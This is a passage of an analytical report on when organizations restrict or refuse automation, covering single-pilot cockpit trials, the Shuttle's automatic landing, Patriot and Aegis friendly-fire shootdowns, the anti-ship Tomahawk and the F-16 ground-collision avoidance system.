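This is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to recruit them, and five crews are too few for a statistical test. Both woken pilots with usable sleep recordings were in the lightest stage of sleep, so the experiment did not test waking from deep sleep. Because the airport closure came first, the first officers were already awake when the fire broke out.

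Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. But the participants had arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average, and they could not use coffee or snacks to stay alert as they normally would. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being alone from that of already being tired, although solitude plausibly makes tiredness harder to resist. Zon and Roelen found no good evidence on how long periods alone in a cockpit affect pilots.

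The second experiment concerned *cross-checking*, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions and actions. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator for two flights each. In one flight, a passenger became increasingly ill. In the other, the hydraulic system had a double failure. A first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside. After being called back, the captain had to wait for a 15-minute recovery period to end before joining any decision.

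In 8 of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a new destination without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of those the crew later changed it. One first officer headed for Lisbon, where a runway restriction would have meant landing with a strong tailwind, and recognized the mistake only when the two pilots reviewed the situation together. Waiting could also be risky. Another first officer continued toward Iceland until the captain could take part, moving away from airports in Britain while the display showed a warning to land as soon as possible.

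These flights show how decisions can go wrong when one pilot is alone, but not how much more often that happens than with two. The experiment had no comparison flights with two pilots on duty throughout, and two pilots can also choose the wrong airport. The captains also didn't sleep, so they returned more alert than they would have been in service. The captain was always the one resting, so first officers faced a conflict between acting quickly and respecting the captain's authority. Airlines could reduce that conflict by stating in advance which decisions the first officer may make.

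A more basic problem was that the pilot at the controls would have to keep a seat belt fastened for the whole period in case of turbulence, and so could not use the toilet. Zon and Roelen put the average time between toilet breaks for healthy pilots at a little over two hours, slightly less than the 150 minutes in the plan.

### The verdict and the evidence EASA wants

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, replacing cross-checks and dealing with sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could make up for the lost cross-checks.

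EASA said the result matched its expectations, and turned its rulemaking toward new cockpit technology for aircraft that still have two pilots on duty. It envisions a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. The agency will consider smaller crews only if such systems are shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot service.

This is a sensible way to gather evidence, because the second pilot protects the flight while the monitor is on trial, and the airline could compare the monitor's alarms with what that pilot noticed. Data on drowsiness would accumulate quickly. At the survey's rate for subtle incapacitation, 100 cases would take about 43,500 flight hours. At the published rate for medical incapacitation, 100 cases would take about 220 million hours, so manufacturers will have to rely on simulators and medical studies for much of that evidence.

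EASA has not said how good the results must be, so aircraft makers know what kind of evidence to collect but not how much would be enough. The FDA's conditions for Sedasys were more precise, specifying the number of patients and a maximum failure rate.

### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' case

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better design can make up for the missing pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list the aims that Airbus presented in 2022, which include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, helping the pilot with system failures and making the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events. Another argument is that current practice has its own weaknesses. Many pilots in the survey said that they or a colleague had fallen asleep on duty. Planned sleep might leave crews fresher for landing than struggling to stay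 awake, though Zon and Roelen could not say whether it would.

Zon and Roelen expect no significant savings from the plan unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' flying hours, which has not happened. Under the existing limits, airlines would pay for new equipment and training without being able to use their crews for longer. The savings would come from letting two pilots fly the routes that now require three or four.

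The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, which represent pilots, want two pilots at the controls throughout the flight and regard the plan as cost-cutting. They argue that the second pilot is a safeguard as well as someone to share the work. They also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as the anesthesiologists who opposed Sedasys had in protecting their own. But the EASA study, conducted by researchers with no comparable stake in pilots' employment, supports the associations' main technical arguments.

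Both organizations joined the project's consultation group, alongside Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. Because the subject was sensitive, the project stayed off social media and out of public conferences, and its final event, planned as a public one for at least 50 people, became a restricted meeting of 28 (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). EASA did publish the technical reports, so critics can check the reasoning.

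Both sides can cite a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024. The first officer lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot alone for about 10 minutes, according to Dubois in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable, as the manufacturers would expect. But nothing on board alerted the captain, who found out only when trying to return to the cockpit. If the captain had been asleep, the delay could have been much longer.

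The evidence has not become more favorable to the manufacturers since June 2025. *eMCO Medical Considerations*, a July 2025 medical paper available from the US pilots' union ALPA, also finds that no existing algorithm can reliably detect incapacitation in flight. Airbus and Cathay Pacific had been working toward A350 flights with one pilot in cruise from around 2025, but EASA did not approve them in time.

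### The Shuttle's automatic landing system

The Space Shuttle came back from orbit as a glider, so it had only one chance to land. It approached the runway several times more steeply than an airliner and leveled out in roughly the last half-minute. Computers flew most of the re-entry and, using radio beams from the runway, could also guide the orbiter through the approach and touchdown. The crew still had to lower the landing gear. Nobody could raise it again in flight, and a software fault that lowered it during re-entry could have destroyed the orbiter.

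NASA tested the Shuttle's automatic landing system on STS-2 in November 1981 and STS-3 in March 1982, letting it fly part of the approach before the commander took over. On STS-3 the handover came very late, so the commander, Jack Lousma, had only moments to get used to the controls while the orbiter was fast and close to the ground. The landing gear locked seconds before touchdown. As the nose was coming down toward the runway, it rose again, then dropped hard.

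A pilot who has been flying for several minutes has learned how the aircraft responds to the controls, but Lousma had to learn this during the part of the flight with the least room for error. The trouble on STS-3 therefore came mainly from the late handover, and it provided little evidence of how well the computers would have landed the orbiter. It did show that a partial test can be more dangerous than either a fully manual or a fully automatic landing. On later missions, commanders normally took over a few minutes before touchdown, once the orbiter had slowed below the speed of sound.

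The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire to advise NASA, pressed for an operational automatic landing system around 1990. NASA was preparing for missions of two weeks or more, and pilots who have been weightless for that long may return weak or dizzy. A crew in that condition might need the automatic system, so it would be safer to test it before an emergency.

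NASA planned a full automatic landing for STS-53, which flew in December 1992, but canceled the test before launch. It appears to have decided that a backup that crews might never need did not justify the risk. That concern was reasonable, because if the system went wrong near the ground, the commander would have had to take over even later than Lousma did, with no chance of a second approach. Crews had also landed by hand about 50 times without losing an orbiter. But the panel was worried about how a badly weakened pilot would perform, which those landings could not show.

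### Buran and the empty Shuttle

By then the Soviet Union had landed a similar spacecraft automatically. On November 15, 1988, its shuttle Buran circled the Earth twice with nobody on board and landed at the Baikonur launch site in a strong crosswind, within a few meters of the runway's center line. Buran never flew again, and one success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on a single flight. Better evidence comes from the preparation, in which Soviet test pilots rehearsed automatic landings in a version of Buran with jet engines, where they could take over or go around for another attempt.

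Buran's designers had also made it able to fly without a crew, so its first landing from orbit put no astronauts at risk. The Shuttle needed a crew to operate it, so any full test of automatic landing would have had people on board. NASA's refusal to run that test resulted partly from that design decision, made many years earlier.

NASA eventually prepared to rely on the system anyway. After Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven, NASA planned for the crew of a damaged orbiter to take shelter on the International Space Station. In 2006 STS-121 carried a cable about 8.5 meters long that could connect cockpit switches to the orbiter's radio command link. Astronauts would have installed it before leaving a damaged orbiter. Controllers on the ground could then have lowered the landing gear and operated other switches while the automatic system flew the approach.

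Vandenberg, on the California coast, became the preferred landing site, where controllers could ditch a failing orbiter in the Pacific. NASA never needed to use the arrangement. The automatic system had still not completed a landing, but with nobody on board, the main risk to life was to people on the ground, and the alternative was to discard the orbiter.

### When a refusal prevents its own test

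The Shuttles made 133 landings before they retired in 2011, none of them automatic to touchdown. By then the case against using the automatic landing system had become circular, because NASA would not trust the system until it had landed a Shuttle successfully, and would not attempt such a landing until it trusted the system. If the automation is safe, an organization that refuses it on these grounds will not find out, and so cannot correct its mistake.

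Refusing to test can still be the right decision. Suppose that one Shuttle flight in 1,000 would have lost its crew without a proven automatic landing system. There were 83 more flights after STS-53, so the system would have saved about 0.08 crews on average. On those invented figures, a test with more than an 8% chance of killing its crew would have done more harm than good. The real threshold would have been lower, because a desperate crew could have switched on the untested system anyway, and it might have worked. But NASA could have gathered some of the evidence at less risk. It trained its commanders in business jets modified to glide like the orbiter, and those jets could test the guidance on approach, though not the orbiter's behavior at touchdown.

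EASA is in an easier position because its proposed trials add little risk. An alertness monitor can run on an ordinary flight without controlling anything, and if it fails, the second pilot is still there. But EASA does not build or buy the equipment. Manufacturers have to develop it, and airlines have to pay for it while still employing full crews. If airlines decide a monitor is not worth having until it allows them to employ fewer pilots, EASA may never get the data it has asked for.

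## Choosing what to restrict: Patriot and Tomahawk missiles

NASA lost little by leaving automatic landing unused, because astronauts could land the Shuttle by hand. The US Army had no such fallback for its Patriot air-defense system, because a ballistic missile can arrive within minutes and soldiers cannot manually perform every step needed to intercept it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Commanders then had to decide which part of the automation to restrict while Iraqi missiles were still a threat.

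### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch screens. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the radar tracks objects in the air, and computers use their speed, height and path to classify them as friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft or particular kinds of missile. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not answer either.

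The Patriot system has separate settings for identifying an object and for firing at it. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threats but does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that early research found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use that mode.

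This early restriction lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army had a good reason to make this exception for ballistic missiles, but it was impressed by the mode and kept using it after the war. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. By 2002, automatic engagement had gone from an exception to the default.

### The Tornado

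Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path as it began to descend matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

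The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. This left them without a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft returning home.

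The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The inquiry had witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably the better one, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and both British airmen died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms.

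Sources disagree about which mode the battery was in. A presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) says the shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. The British inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests a human decision. If so, a ban on automatic firing would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification.

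### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, units left the automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the military's findings. Operators at one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, operators at another battery also thought they saw a missile heading for them, and each report made the others seem more reliable.

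However, the reports were not independent, and two batteries could agree because they shared a fault. *Machine Failing*, an academic study of software in military accidents, explains that signals from Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

An officer at the command center then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own radar to search for a ballistic missile, but found White's aircraft instead and hit it. The military's public summary says that the center ordered the launch, but Hawley's version is more detailed and agrees with *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), an account by a Texas television reporter who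 had earlier been embedded with the battalion.

The standby precaution was meant to give people more control, but it contributed to White's death because it gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire.

Riggs reports that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 change into a missile on its screen but avoided the same mistake. That crew had more time, and its officers examined the flight data before obeying an order to launch. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the display and did not fire. These details come from unnamed Army sources, and the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check them against a recording.

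The Army also had warning of the problem. Riggs saw false tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and describes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had also seen them. The Army did not pass on the battery's experience to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

### What two shootdowns in 11 engagements can show

During the invasion, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes an American F-16 firing at a Patriot radar. That incident is some evidence of how pilots felt about Patriot, but it was not a Patriot engagement.

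Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If each had carried the same independent chance of error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. But the engagements were not independent, because they involved the same software and crews changed their procedures after the Tornado's loss.

The percentage also depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft were in the sky. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at six more because of where they were going to land. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so an error on just one flight in 20,000 would cause about two shootdowns. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate would produce a much lower percentage.

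How each error happened is more useful than the percentage for choosing a restriction. The Tornado matched overly broad criteria for one kind of missile, while the F/A-18 became associated with a false track for another kind. A fix for one error might not have prevented the other.

### The restrictions that followed

After White's death, US commanders barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, according to an article in Trench Art, an online military publication. The article draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war but does not name the commander who gave the order or say how long the order lasted.

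Army Patriot units work under Air Force control, and Hawley reports that the Air Force imposed a stricter limit by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Crews could still track and classify objects, but they needed specific approval from an Air Force controller for every shot. A ballistic missile could land before that approval came, so in Hawley's judgment the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat.

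No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles needed to be intercepted. The restriction did no visible harm, but only because of luck. If Iraq had fired a missile at a crowded base the following week, the same decision could have looked reckless.

Similar limits on firing authority were still in place in 2017, 14 years later. The Army's own guidance against automatic mode had lasted about seven years, from 1984 to 1991. One likely reason is that the Army could drop its own guidance when it wanted faster firing, whereas another service controlled the later limit and had aircraft to protect.

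The Army eventually replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe. Under this setting, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This separates readying a launcher from agreeing to fire, so an order like the one on April 2 would no longer launch a missile by itself.

### Training crews and leaving time to fire

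Hawley argues that restricting the mode doesn't fix the main fault, which is automation bias. If a crew approves whatever the computer recommends, a semi-automatic system works like an automatic one with a short delay. Hawley blames the Army for encouraging this bias. After 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Crews practiced fixed drills and rarely had to judge whether the computer was right.

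Later tests support this argument. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too common. Hawley's team also worked with the Army's air-defense school on a demonstration course in which crews repeatedly practiced difficult cases under expert instructors. The course had good results, and units gained access to more training equipment, but Armed Forces Journal reports that the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

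Hawley has made the same argument since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also recommended more operator control and training with confusing, unexpected scenarios. The two crews that held their fire in April 2003 provide further evidence that skeptical operators can catch the computer's errors, although one crew had extra time and the other had just learned of a fatal mistake.

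Hawley's own research also suggests that training has limits. People are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and Hawley doubts that anyone can define adequate training for the job. Better training would probably prevent some shootdowns, but operators still could not resolve every ambiguous track in a minute.

The main argument for automatic firing is that missile attacks leave too little time for human approval. Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to the presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare. Detection, classification and the interceptor's flight take up part of that time, and in a large attack the crew would have to approve many shots at once. Hawley accepts this argument and supports a high level of automation against such attacks.

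Failing to stop a missile can also kill more people than shooting down a friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* notes that in 1991 a Scud killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception. That is more than nine times the number killed in the 2003 shootdowns.

These are good reasons to have an automatic mode, but not to leave it on all the time. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board found the largely automatic procedures of 2003 suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted. A commander could require human approval by default and allow automatic firing only when a large attack seems likely. But when the mode changes back and forth, people can lose track of the current setting, as the officer who readied the launchers on April 2 apparently did.

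### How the Navy handled Aegis

The Navy relied more on people with Aegis, its counterpart to Patriot. Kahn and colleagues note that several trained sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. It told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer, or to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

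This approach needs a large crew like a cruiser's, which a Patriot van does not have. The Army moved toward the Navy's arrangement after 2003. According to Hawley, the Army no longer considered two people in a van sufficient, so in 2006 it tested a coordination center similar in concept to an Aegis cruiser's control room.

Adding people does not help if the display misleads them. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending aircraft. *Machine Failing* explains that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work it out during a battle by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

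Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have received data on a descending aircraft. The Navy had left the decision to people, but a design choice from years earlier made it easy for them to make the wrong one.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

A military can also remove an automated weapon altogether. The US Navy retired the anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1990s, and one explanation is that the Navy feared the missile would attack the wrong ship. If that were the main reason, the Tomahawk would be a rare case of a military giving up a working autonomous weapon because of the risk of accidents.

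The fear would have been reasonable. The missile could fly about 250 nautical miles, which took roughly half an hour. In that time a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction. The missile therefore flew to the area where the target was expected, switched on its radar and searched. The ship that launched it could not send it a new position or call it back, and it might find a merchant ship in the search area before it found the target.

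In December 1988, during a US exercise near Hawaii, a Harpoon missile mistakenly hit the Indian merchant ship Jagvivek and killed a crew member. Harpoon had a shorter range than the anti-ship Tomahawk but a similar radar seeker, and the Navy still kept it in service for decades. If the Navy had objected to missiles that choose a ship by radar, it would probably have retired Harpoon too.

Poor targeting data explains the different treatment better. A Harpoon covers its range of about 70 nautical miles in around nine minutes, before its target can go far. For the Tomahawk, the Navy needed to locate a ship hundreds of miles away, distinguish it from nearby traffic and pass on its position almost immediately, which was difficult in the 1980s. This explanation overlaps with the safety one, because an outdated position both wastes missiles and endangers other ships. But it implies that the Navy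 would have accepted the missile's autonomy if it had had better targeting data.

The end of the Cold War gave the Navy another reason to convert its anti-ship Tomahawks to land-attack missiles. The Soviet fleet, their intended target, was no longer an urgent threat, and land-attack Tomahawks were in demand after the Navy fired nearly 300 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. The Navy would have converted the anti-ship missiles even if it had not worried about hitting the wrong ship.

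As China's navy grew, the United States returned to long-range anti-ship missiles, including a new version of the Tomahawk. This would be expected if weak demand and poor data led to the earlier retirement. A safety motive is also possible, since better sensors reduce the risk to other ships too. But unless accident risk appears as a reason in Navy records from the time of the retirement, the Tomahawk does not meet this study's test for a refusal on safety grounds.

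### The Red Sea and Kuwait

Two recent friendly-fire incidents may look like repeats of 2003. On December 22, 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It also fired at another F/A-18 and missed. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

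Identification equipment had failed before the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a three-hour outage that evening of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, cites a logbook that recorded an average of eleven identification friend or foe (IFF) faults a day in the previous week. In the five hours before the shootdown, the ship's IFF failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported this to the carrier group's command. Sailors wrongly believed the equipment was working.

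A human nevertheless made the decision to fire. The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. They also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up to stop a mistake, according to their summary in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A ban on automatic firing would not have prevented this shootdown, but a rule against treating a silent aircraft as hostile while the ship's own IFF was unreliable might have.

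The incident in Kuwait provides even less evidence about automation. On March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which could suggest a ground-based system such as Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* connected the case to the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024.

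Later reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. The War Zone relays a Wall Street Journal story saying so, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites similar reporting by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Data News noted that neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June three Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in claiming credit, said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion.

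If a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, its pilot probably chose the targets. None of these reports describes an automated decision to fire, so the incident is not evidence for restricting automation.

### Remove, lock, narrow or retrain

After an automated weapon shoots down a friendly aircraft, a commander can withdraw the weapon, disable one of its modes, restrict it to fewer kinds of targets, or retrain its crews. The table gives estimates of the effect each choice would have had in 2003.

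| Choice | Tornado | F/A-18 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the battery | Saved | Saved | No defense against missiles |
| Require approval for every shot | Probably lost anyway | Possibly saved, if someone had checked the target's speed | Slower response to a missile attack |
| Tighten the criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably saved | Lost anyway | An unusual missile might get through |
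| Retrain crews to question the display | Possibly saved | Possibly saved | Years of work, and soldiers who stay in the job |

An organization can remove some units of a system and keep the rest. The Defense Science Board thought the coalition had deployed more Patriots than the threat required, with 40 American batteries and 22 from other countries. Fewer batteries would have meant fewer chances of error and probably less interference between radars.

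Restricting automatic fire to one class of target works only if the system classifies targets correctly. The batteries involved in White's death were already in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles, which should have excluded aircraft but didn't because the computer was following a false missile track. Where classification is unreliable, it is safer to use limits that don't depend on it, such as allowing automatic fire only during a confirmed missile attack or away from the routes that friendly aircraft use.

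Locking a mode is fast, because commanders can order it the same day. It makes sense as a first step if the new procedure is simple enough to follow under pressure and someone tests it before relying on it. Retraining takes far longer. According to research that Hawley cites in Armed Forces Journal, operators of systems like Patriot need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and the Army's personnel system often reassigned them before then.

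## Weighing what refusal costs and what the human adds: fighter jets and self-driving cars

The 2003 limits on Patriot happened to do no visible harm. But pilots died in crashes that the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) could probably have prevented had it been installed sooner. Auto-GCAS takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Engineers began developing it in 1984, but the Air Force did not start installing it in ordinary F-16s until September 2014.

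In these crashes the aircraft usually works properly, but the pilot is disoriented, is concentrating on a target, or has passed out in a hard turn. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident. The Air Force had added six warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate had not changed. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that sounded too early.

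### How the jet decides to take over

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the aircraft's path and compares that path with a profile it builds of the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

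The hard part was deciding when the system should act. A computer that pulls up too early ruins a low-level attack, and pilots will switch it off. To find the limit, engineers had test pilots fly toward the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Earlier designers had measured safety margins in height, but the engineers found that time worked better. Pilots did not mind a recovery that began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, Auto-GCAS acts even later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. That is too late for a person to recover the aircraft unaided, so the system almost never takes away a decision the pilot could still have made.

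Most of the engineers and test pilots surveyed accepted this degree of automation. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the pilots chose the seventh step, at which the machine acts by itself and then informs the person.

### Why it took 30 years

Pilots had objected at first. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community". *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, to whom false alarms mattered most. This was partly a safety concern, since an unwanted pull-up during close formation flying could itself cause an accident.

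Pilots also insisted on having final control, so the test team let them override the system at any time, according to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace center that led EASA's cockpit study. But in tests, even a slight push in the wrong direction during a recovery sent the aircraft below its minimum safe height, which changed the team's view of the override. Pilots can still turn off the fielded system, and they can add to its pull-up. The first pilot it saved pulled seven g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

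Commanders objected instead that the system was not cost-effective. The Air Force made that judgment in 1999, according to Scarpa (2015), in *Two Stories of Making a Difference in Aerospace Medicine with AsMA*. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, though Niedober and colleagues date the first version that worked across the F-16's whole range of flight to 1998.

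In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the program and found that the study used against it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Mapes obtained the hours and showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

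The Pentagon had meanwhile ordered the services to halve their accidents, and a later study concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. Serious work on an operational version began in early 2007. By the fall of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, and fielding took four more years.

Auto-GCAS is therefore only partly a case of refusal on safety grounds. Pilots feared interference, but the Air Force's stated reason in 1999 was money, and according to NLR's account, cost savings "ultimately sold" the system. It is still a good case for measuring the harm caused by delay, because investigators can examine each activation afterwards.

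### Pilots saved, and pilots lost to the delay

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, reports that it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That is the latest official total for pilots, though the page is undated. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Both totals already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

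Counting a "save" requires judging what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one. In one disputed case, the software sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up unaided. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to rescue them may fly more aggressively. If so, some saves follow from dangerous flying that the system itself encouraged.

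The saves still allow a rough estimate of how many pilots died because of the delay. By 2022 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving 11 F-16 pilots in about seven and a half years, or roughly 1.5 a year. The final program took about seven and a half years from serious work to first installation, so a favorable decision in 1999 would probably have put the system in service around 2006 or 2007, some eight years earlier than it arrived. At the same rate, it would have saved about 12 more pilots in those eight years. The F-16 fleet was larger then and the technology less mature, so the true number could be well above or below that.

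Two F-16 pilots died in crashes in late 2014, just as installation was beginning. Soon afterwards, the system saved a pilot over the Mediterranean who had known both of them. The pilot wrote to the developers that both crashes might have been preventable. More than 300 older F-16s had analog flight controls with no software to update, and Popular Science reported that they were not due to start receiving the system until early 2022.

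The US Navy waited even longer to install Auto-GCAS. Its budget request for 2026 says that the system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that installation will now begin.

### Bainbridge's argument about the person who supervises

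Auto-GCAS monitors for a lapse while the pilot flies. Many organizations that are wary of automation reverse these roles and have a person monitor the machine while it does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why this is difficult.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rest and with taking over when the machine fails. Both take more skill than ordinary operation, because conditions are usually abnormal. But skill fades without practice, and the operator gets less practice once the machine does the routine work. An operator who has only been watching also has to work out what state the plant is in before doing anything useful.

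People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience handling problems.

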